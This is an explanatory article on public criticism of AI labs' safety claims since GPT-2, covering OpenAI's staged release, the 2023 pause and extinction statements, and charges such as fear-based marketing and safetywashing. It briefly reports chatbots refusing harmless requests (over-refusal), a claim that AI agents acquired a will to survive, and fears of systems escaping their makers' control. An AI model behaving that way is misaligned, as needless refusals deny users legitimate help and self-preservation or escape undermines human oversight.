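# Public Criticism of AI Labs' Safety Claims since GPT-2

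## What AI labs say about safety, and who has objected

The companies that build the most capable AI systems make public claims about how dangerous AI is, how safe their own products are and how carefully they work. Outsiders, and some of the companies' own staff, have disputed these claims since February 2019. On 14 February OpenAI, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced a text-writing system called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. A day later, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) reported that academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly badly. The following week, Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that researchers were accusing OpenAI of a media stunt. In November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement against Anthropic, calling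 it "not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and industry insiders had long thought it more cautious than most labs.

In 2019, most critics thought OpenAI was too cautious. As of 2026, many critics think the labs are reckless, though plenty of people still think they are too cautious.

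### Language models and frontier labs

GPT-2 was an early large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. Training improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers used to calculate them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. By predicting one word after another, a single model can write news stories, summaries and product reviews. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on models of this kind, which their makers train further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Some labs keep the parameters private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight.

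A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose models as those that can do a wide variety of tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without any threshold for parameters or computing power, so the boundary moves as models improve.

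### Four kinds of safety statement

Safety rhetoric here means AI labs' public statements about the dangers of AI, the safety of their products, or their own caution. These three kinds of claims need quite different checks.

Some of the labs' safety statements warn about a particular model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible misuses, and released only a much smaller version. It can become clear within a few years whether a warning like this was right, once other people have the model or one as good.

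Warnings about AI in general are harder to check. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They meant existential risk, which covers human extinction and permanent loss of human control over the future. Their warning was about systems that did not exist yet, so a few years without a catastrophe would not have proved it wrong.

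A lab may also claim that a product is safe, or safe enough. Labs usually make such claims in a system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with a model, or in a separate risk report. In one risk report, Anthropic judged the risk low. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

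A lab's promises about its own conduct are the easiest to check, at least when they include a date or a condition. In its GPT-2 post, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy publicly again in six months. Anthropic made a much more demanding promise to pause development unilaterally if adequate safety measures were not in place. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026) reported that the company removed this commitment in February 2026. The promise had been part of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

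AI labs' announcements mix different kinds of statements about safety. The original text of OpenAI's GPT-2 post contained a warning, a promise, an admission that the company was "not sure" it had made the right decision, and a closing notice that OpenAI was hiring.

### The two statements of 2023

Two open statements appeared in the spring after ChatGPT had made language models famous, and much of the later argument refers back to them.

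The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, issued the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. OpenAI had written that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and the signatories answered, "That point is now." In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published on 31 March, the institute said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on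 products already on the market.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute had 27,565 by 5 May. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some signatories ran AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Elon Musk signed as head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter, and announced his own AI lab, xAI, later that year. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

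Those three chief executives did sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no measures. The center wanted a short text to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them.

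Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. Among the lab heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew the most press attention. Mustafa Suleyman, then of Inflection AI, signed too, as did Mostaque, two co-founders of xAI and Microsoft's chief technology officer. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. On the day of the release, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

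### The critics and what they want

Academic researchers who favour openness were the first to object. They want labs to publish models and code so that others can verify the results and build on them. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made that case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that many machine-learning researchers saw the GPT-2 post as a bid for attention, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it.

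Scholars of present harms study what AI systems already do to people through fraud, bias, surveillance, unsafe advice or military use, and they want labs and lawmakers to address those harms before hypothetical catastrophes. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, placed the danger "in the present" in a June 2026 survey of the labs' critics by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. She was referring to job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. Others in this camp object to the labs' choice of whom to consult. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, complained that Anthropic had consulted large companies about the risks of its Claude Mythos model but no labour union or civil society group. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace the tension between people worried about immediate harms and those worried about future ones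 back several years, but call the conflict "apparent". The pause letter gives some support for that view, since it cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, all of them associated with the study of present harms.

Some investors and officials want few or no new rules for AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported both remarks in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen described "tech ethics" and "risk management" as part of a campaign against technology and listed the precautionary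 principle among his enemies, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*.

Advocates of slowing AI down mostly believe the labs' warnings and want the labs to act on them. They include the Future of Life Institute and Stop AI, a protest movement that regards the labs' commitments as empty words. The Center for AI Safety, which collected the lab heads' signatures in 2023, is now among them too. It published the November 2026 statement against Anthropic, titled "MisAnthropic".

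Former employees' criticism is influential because they have worked inside a lab, but they disagree with one another. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September 2026 and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that month that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI.

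Rival companies, which stand to gain customers, have also objected. Musk predicted that Anthropic would "ironically, be Misanthropic", according to The News International's *Elon Musk pokes fun at Anthropic, calls it 'misanthropic'*. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed both the extinction statement of 2023 and the statement against Anthropic.

Ordinary users' objections appear less often in the press. On a forum for people learning to build AI, in the thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI* (2019), one person responded to the GPT-2 warning by saying that cars can run people over and we drive them anyway. Another suggested that OpenAI change its "marketing name". Once chatbots arrived, users had a more practical complaint. They wanted a product that did what they asked, but chatbots were refusing harmless requests because they resembled harmful ones, a problem known as over-refusal.

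People with opposite aims attack Anthropic. Sacks argues that Anthropic wants regulation to sideline its competitors. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger regulation, objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) to a bill Anthropic had drafted, partly because of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Mint, the MisAnthropic statement drew support from people who want AI to advance faster and from people who want it to slow down.

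### The eight charges

The dates in the table mark when each charge became prominent, but earlier versions of some had already appeared. One day after the GPT-2 announcement, Howard recorded the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (July 2023) described a "paradox at the heart of Anthropic", whose founders wanted to put safety first but believed they had to build advanced models to do it.

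| Charge | What critics allege | Prominent since | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated danger | A lab overstates the harm that a model could do | 2019 | Others obtain the model or an equal one, and little of the predicted misuse follows |
| Fear-based marketing | A lab stresses a product's danger so that it seems more powerful and more valuable | 2023 | Internal documents that reveal the motive; warnings timed to launches or fundraising; buyers and investors who respond to them |
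| Distraction from present harms | Talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already causes | 2023 | A measurable fall in coverage, funding or lawmaking on present harms as talk of extinction rises |
| Regulatory capture | Labs shape the rules to serve their own interest over the public's | 2023 | Lobbying records in which a lab backs rules that burden its rivals, or weakens rules that would bind it |
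| Censorship under the name of safety | Chatbots refuse legitimate requests to protect a brand or favour a viewpoint | 2023 | High rates of over-refusal in tests; refusals that follow the risk of embarrassment more closely than the risk of harm |
| Safetywashing | A lab misleadingly presents its work, its products or itself as safer, or as doing more for safety, than is true | 2024 | Outside tests that contradict a safety claim; "safety" scores that rise merely because models become more capable |
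| Broken commitments | A lab drops or ignores what it promised | 2024 | The text of a promise set beside the lab's later conduct |
| Racing to build what one warns against | A lab hurries towards a technology that it calls potentially catastrophic | 2026 | Warnings about a capability set beside spending, plans or investor documents that pursue it |

### Timeline

- **February 2019:** OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model, and researchers accuse it of hype. In May it turns to staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while it watches for misuse.
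- **March 2021:** Bender, Gebru and two colleagues publish *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **May 2023:** The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign the extinction statement.
- **2025:** Twelve companies publish or update frontier safety frameworks.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic drops its commitment to pause on its own if safeguards fall short.
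- **April 2026:** Anthropic warns selected companies about Claude Mythos before any public release.
- **June 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic file preliminary papers for stock market listings. In the same weeks both discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human work.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic take their warnings to the United Nations.
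- **November 2026:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the MisAnthropic statement on the 18th, and Anthropic's shares begin trading on the 19th.

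## Withholding models: GPT-2 and the charge of exaggerated danger

Critics first widely accused a lab of exaggerating danger in February 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model nine months later and reported almost no misuse. Many people concluded that the warning had been false, though there are other possible explanations for the same facts. People still cite the case when a lab withholds a model, as they did in 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

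### The announcement and the headlines

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, code for generating text with it, and a small version with 117 million parameters. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI said that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Propagandists and spammers could already write such text by hand, but a good text generator would make it cheaper to produce.

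OpenAI was fairly modest about what GPT-2 could do. Its researchers usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. Even on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, the text was reasonable only about half the time. The model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It claimed only that withholding the model would initially limit who could publish one like it and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

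Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that his colleagues had soon found they could easily produce "malicious-esque content". But according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*, he also said that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm" yet and that this might change after two or three more years of progress.

OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the model because it was worried about malicious uses, and that it was not sure this was right. Most readers saw a simpler account. Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, told readers of the Independent that the software was too dangerous to make public. The day before, the technology forum Slashdot had run a more careful headline, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019), but OpenAI had not written that either.

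OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion. It emailed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement, and The Next Web complained that half of the email was about GPT-2 and the other half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general. Days after the headlines appeared, OpenAI said that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe but had not known it to be dangerous, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general.

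### Nine months of releases

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. It revised its parameter counts slightly, so its later reports give 124 million parameters for the 117-million model released in February. Synced (2019) dated the final release to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
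| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report, a better detector |

In its February post, OpenAI gave no such schedule and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it also listed the factors it weighed: how easily people could use each model size to generate coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, signs of misuse, demand for good uses, and outside advice. It judged the May model riskier than February's but much less risky than the full model, and judged that many other groups could already replicate it.

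### What the critics objected to

The critics made several separate complaints. A reader can accept one and reject another.

Some critics considered GPT-2 an ordinary advance. Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind it, reported that many academics thought the press should ignore the model because it was nothing special. Its design was similar to that of OpenAI's previous model, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient that OpenAI had not shown GPT-2 to be better than openly available models such as Google's BERT. He also criticized OpenAI's featured sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in which the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second.

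The test results give some support to both sides. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on a long stretch of the preceding text. GPT-2 got 63% right, against a previous record of 59% and a human score above 95%. It improved far more on perplexity, a measure of how much probability a model gives to the correct word, scoring 8.6 against a previous best of 99. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over ten words would score 10. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, emphasized the perplexity result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang. Ryan Lowe, in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, agreed that OpenAI had contributed no new algorithm. But the unicorn story shocked him, as someone who had worked on dialogue systems in 2016 and searched through his own model's output for a single plausible sentence. The critics were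 right about the design but wrong to think that this left nothing to report, because hardly anyone had known how well a scaled-up version would write.

Another complaint was that secrecy prevented others from replicating results. Zhang worried that other labs, including some with less of a reputation for honesty, would copy OpenAI's secrecy, and that nobody could then check their claims. He did not think anyone would doubt OpenAI's own result.

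The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that replicating GPT-2 would cost roughly $50,000 in rented hardware, and perhaps twice that after the usual false starts. OpenAI had trained its earlier model on eight graphics processors for a month, so a model ten times larger would need about 80 of them. A government or a large company could easily pay for this, but a small research group often could not. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the people Howard feared most, foreign powers with money for propaganda, while keeping it from many of those who might study defences. Zelikman, who took the other side of the argument, conceded this point.

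Other groups soon reproduced GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from that month, said replication was impossible without OpenAI's code and training details, but then reported that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had just managed it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, noted that the students published their model partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later a signatory of the pause letter, had planned to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

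Critics also objected that OpenAI let journalists try the model before researchers could. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, wrote on Twitter that he knew of no researcher who had seen the large model, though journalists had, and accused OpenAI of deliberately inflating the story. According to the World Economic Forum (2019), Wired typed in "Hillary Clinton and George Soros" and got political conspiracy theories back. The Guardian tried the opening line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to BetaNews' *Fake news*. The complaint is hard to answer, because a professor could have used the model under supervision as safely as a reporter could.

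OpenAI partly corrected this in May, when it began sharing the larger models with outside partners. Four universities and institutes eventually studied them. OpenAI's standard contract limited partners to approved research and required them to send progress updates every four weeks and manuscripts 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but it would decide what counted as one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not seem to risk losing it by publishing unflattering results.

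Critics mainly complained that OpenAI had asserted a danger without evidence. Zhang thought none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. OpenAI did have one demonstration close to a real misuse, a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews for a chosen star rating. But in February it published no estimate of how likely serious misuse was, and no test of whether the model would help a propagandist more than existing tools did.

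Clark answered that nobody can anticipate everything such a model can do, so people have to experiment with it. He added that many outsiders were better than OpenAI at thinking up malicious uses. That is a fair reason for caution, but also a reason to have given some of those outsiders access to the model from the start.

### The case for holding back

Zhang also argued that even if the danger was real, OpenAI should have let people use GPT-2, because that was the best way to make its abilities as widely known as possible. He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people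 knew that photographs could be altered, whereas today everyone knows about Photoshop, and society has survived it.

Zelikman answered that text is different from pictures. People mostly tell each other about the world in words, and a forum is not much use if nobody can tell which comments come from people. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. When someone flooded America's telecoms regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording gave the campaign away. A model like GPT-2 could write thousands of short comments, all different, in support of anything. Zelikman disliked the prospect that readers who knew this might demand proof of identity from everyone online, or listen only to people they already trusted.

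Howard took the danger just as seriously and was sure that people would use the technology maliciously. Security researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn the people affected before publishing the details, so that attackers do not get a head start, and Howard did not want AI researchers to adopt a looser standard. But he also thought the only practical defence against machine-written propaganda was to use the same tools to identify and counter it. He wrote that he did not know whether it was right to release the model, which would bring the misuse forward, or to withhold it, which would leave fewer defences.

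The most durable argument for OpenAI's decision is that models will keep improving, and sooner or later someone will build one that is unsafe to publish. Researchers will then need agreed norms for deciding what to release, to whom and when. Such norms take years to develop, so it is better to practise them early, on a model where a mistake would do little harm. This argument holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous. OpenAI hinted at it in February when it called its decision an experiment and pointed to biotechnology and computer security, where similar debates were much older. Lowe suggested a workshop and a safety checklist for researchers to follow before publishing. He thought the issue deserved attention even if OpenAI had raised it out of greed.

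Some evidence suggests that the practice caught on. Solaiman and colleagues reported that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news model Grover in stages, and that the start-up Hugging Face held back some of its own models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

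The publicity matters because people who mistake a rehearsal for an emergency may discount the next warning. Zelikman saw the publicity as an advantage. Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", he preferred an outright refusal to a temporary delay because it had more emotional force with lawmakers. That argument was unlikely to reassure critics who suspected OpenAI of hype. Zhang proposed announcing a short delay with a fixed release date, which would have allowed much of the same rehearsal with less drama.

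### What OpenAI found about misuse

OpenAI's staff spent the nine months monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three groups: people with little skill, people who could program a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded professionals, such as those working for a state.

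OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2 on public forums. Some people discussed misusing it, and a few announced plans to, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. The discussions had declined by mid-May 2019. OpenAI attributed them to press coverage of its own announcement, so its warning had drawn at least some attention to the misuse it described.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown, however, that misuse was feasible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and each copy produced propaganda for the ideology it was trained on. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories written by GPT-2 and selected by a person. In one group, 72% found the stories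 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later survey, the full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August model's scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

OpenAI's best detector of GPT-2 text was right about 95% of the time, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to use alone. Suppose that 1% of the comments on a website are machine-written, and that the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. Among 10,000 comments, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the flagged comments. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

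These findings warrant some caution because OpenAI was assessing its own warning and its own decision to release the model. It also admitted that its monitoring could hardly detect state-backed groups, which Howard had feared most and which withholding the model was least likely to stop. OpenAI therefore had good evidence about amateurs and fairly good evidence about spammers, but little about governments, several of which had experimented with language models like GPT-2.

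### Does the quiet release refute the warning?

OpenAI predicted only that GPT-2 could cause harm, and after releasing the model it saw no harm in the places where it could look. The usual argument that OpenAI exaggerated the danger misstates both points, since it assumes that OpenAI predicted harm would occur and that no harm occurred.

Perhaps the risk was low and nobody knew that in February. A warning given under uncertainty is not an exaggeration just because the harm doesn't occur. This fits what OpenAI wrote at the time, and Solaiman and colleagues added that before the announcement OpenAI did not know how soon other labs would publish similar systems. But this defence can excuse almost any warning. It is stronger when a lab says beforehand how likely it thinks the harm is and what findings would change its mind. OpenAI gave no probability in February, and the list of factors it published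 in May included no thresholds. The outcome therefore cannot show that OpenAI's forecast was wrong or give OpenAI much credit for it.

The delay may also have helped, since it gave researchers time to study detection. One of their findings partly answers Howard's objection. A detector trained on text from small models does badly on text from large ones, so defenders needed examples from the full model, which OpenAI had published in May, six months before the model itself. It is harder to show that the delay prevented abuse. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, even though the Brown students' replica was public from August and other groups released larger language models before November. If the delay protected anyone, it probably did so in the first six months, before the replica was released.

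The harm may also have come later, from stronger models. Clark had spoken of two or three more years of progress, and OpenAI wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent. The February warning was about large language models in general, so what happened with GPT-2 cannot settle whether it was right. Testing it would require studying fraud and political manipulation involving later systems to see whether the text generator made a difference. If it did, that would support OpenAI's forecast, but the decision to withhold GPT-2 would still have to be defended separately, as practice for later release decisions.

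The charge of exaggeration fits the headlines, and how OpenAI courted them, better than it fits what OpenAI wrote. The critics' best point is about the evidence OpenAI had in February, so later misuse of GPT-2 would not have refuted it.

### From a withheld model to withheld facts

Zhang ended his essay by hoping that 2019 would not be the year machine learning turned from an open field into a closed one. OpenAI's later flagship models did become more closed and, unlike GPT-2, did not eventually get a staged release.

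OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never published them. In June it began offering access through an online interface instead. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model, while other customers could still use the model only through the interface.

Selling access this way has a reasonable safety justification. A company that runs the model itself can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, whereas nobody can recall parameters once people have downloaded them. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but somebody leaked the parameters 12 days after the first hosted version appeared, as Irene Solaiman recounted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But controlling access also lets a company charge for it.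 Solaiman and colleagues had warned in November 2019 that a public interface for producing text at scale would be "a substantial threat", because it would let people without technical skill use the technology. OpenAI opened its own interface seven months later. It could argue that careful control of access kept the interface from posing such a threat, but outsiders had to trust it to exercise that control.

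In 2019, OpenAI published GPT-2's size, its general design and the source of its training data. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave test results but not the model's size, architecture, training data, training method or the computing power used. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of both competition and the safety implications of large models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that OpenAI had provided "even less detail with which to evaluate its new system", and advised people to be wary of claims that it had resolved earlier problems.

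Critics objected to OpenAI citing both danger and competition because the two call for different kinds of secrecy. A lab can show dangerous information to vetted researchers and publish it once the danger has passed, but it will want to keep information that is valuable to rivals from nearly everyone for as long as it has value. OpenAI did not say which facts it was withholding for which reason. GPT-4's size would be of obvious interest to a competitor, but it is much less clear how a spammer would use it. Outside researchers need to know about the training data to look for sources of bias, or to check whether it included the questions used to test the model.

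Safety and commercial reasons for secrecy can overlap. If published methods help less careful companies catch up, then keeping secrets from competitors may also make the world safer. This is a serious argument, and some people who worry about AI races accept it. But a company would keep the same secrets for profit, so outsiders have good grounds to ask for more evidence than the company's word. In February 2019 they had less reason to suspect a commercial motive, because OpenAI was a nonprofit with no language model to sell. Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, considered the possibility that it wanted publicity and donations, but decided to trust people he knew. By 2023, however, OpenAI was selling the product whose details it was withholding.

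Instead of publishing a model in full, a lab could let independent auditors examine the model and its training data in confidence, as the Stanford proposal for a neutral board would allow. Competitors would learn nothing, and the public would get a judgement from someone other than the company selling the model. Later debate over regulation took up whether the law should also restrict open-weight models.

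## The charge that warnings are advertising

In March 2023, the month OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, the technology columnist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that executives kept publicly voicing fears about their own product because those fears helped to sell it. Critics made the same charge in April 2026, when Anthropic kept a model called Claude Mythos from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

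### Fear-based marketing, hype and criti-hype

Ordinary hype overstates what a product can do, so it is at least partly false. Fear-based marketing sells a product by stressing its danger, and it can be entirely true, since a company might accurately describe a real danger because it expects to make money by doing so. Critics therefore need evidence about the product to show that a warning is hype, but evidence about the company's purpose to show that it is marketing.

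Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for exaggeration that comes from critics. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, describes criti-hype as criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. One of its examples is software sold as able to read people's emotions. A critic who calls it a terrifying mind-reader may win a narrow ban, but also supports the manufacturers' claim that it works, which could speed its use in hiring and elsewhere.

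Language models soon attracted criti-hype too. In March 2023 the American senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. Merchant pointed out that this had not happened. At Davos in January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told business and political leaders that AI agents had shown they could acquire the will to survive. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) called such stories "the best advertising money can't buy".

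Some writers now apply Vinsel's word to the companies themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) uses it to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Vinsel's original meaning is worth keeping separate, because a senator or historian who repeats an inflated claim may not be selling anything.

### From Musk to Serazio

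Elon Musk was an early target of this charge. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the suspicion that he warned about AI to win the race to build it, or to increase sales. It also includes the counterargument that Musk had given $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him of trying to win the race through such warnings. This only partly answers the charge, because a donation can also be good publicity.

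Merchant thought that frightening talk helped OpenAI commercially in two ways. It made people curious to try the product and made companies afraid to go without it. He considered the second more important because he doubted that OpenAI would earn most of its income from individuals paying $20 a month. It needed large customers like Microsoft, with which it had a $10 billion deal. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who had found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared missing out. An executive who believes a technology is powerful enough that every competitor will adopt it may buy it whether or not it is useful.

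The argument spread quickly. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quoted Merchant and said, "The paranoia is the marketing." It also recalled Joseph Bernstein's argument, made during the years of anger at social media, that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch. An advertiser who hears that Facebook can swing an election may conclude that it can also sell products. In December 2023, *Views on AI aren't binary* listed several ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, including better public relations and more investment. It added that academics and campaigners could unintentionally promote corporate interests.

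Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, found a precedent in the computer industry of the 1970s. Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to sell competing machines, accused IBM's salespeople of instilling "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in customers who were considering his products. Kherroubi Garcia believes that AI labs have adapted the tactic by stressing the danger of their own products and so presenting themselves as the only people fit to handle them. The comparison doesn't explain why fear would help a lab sell its own product. IBM gained when a nervous customer avoided Amdahl's machine, but a customer who is nervous about Claude can choose not to buy it. Merchant's account supplies a reason to buy, because his nervous executive is more afraid of a competitor with AI than of AI.

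When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, replied in October in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He argued that companies hoping to be among the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction.

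Serazio wrote that the doomsday talk was part of the sale "intentional or not". His claim is therefore much easier to defend than Merchant's, because he has to show only that warnings have a commercial effect, not what Coxon or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, intended. It is also less of an accusation, since people can't be blamed much for a side effect of saying what they believe.

### The argument in five steps

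Put together, the full argument runs as follows.

1. Warnings make a product seem powerful.
2. Seeming powerful brings customers and capital.
3. Labs issue warnings for that reason.
4. The warnings therefore deserve less credence.
5. The danger is therefore not real.

The first two steps concern the effects of warnings, and both could be true even if the third, which concerns motive, were false. Doctors earn money from patients who are worried about their health, but most do not diagnose diseases in order to be paid. Showing motive takes further evidence, such as internal documents. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* rejects the third step outright, partly because many lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

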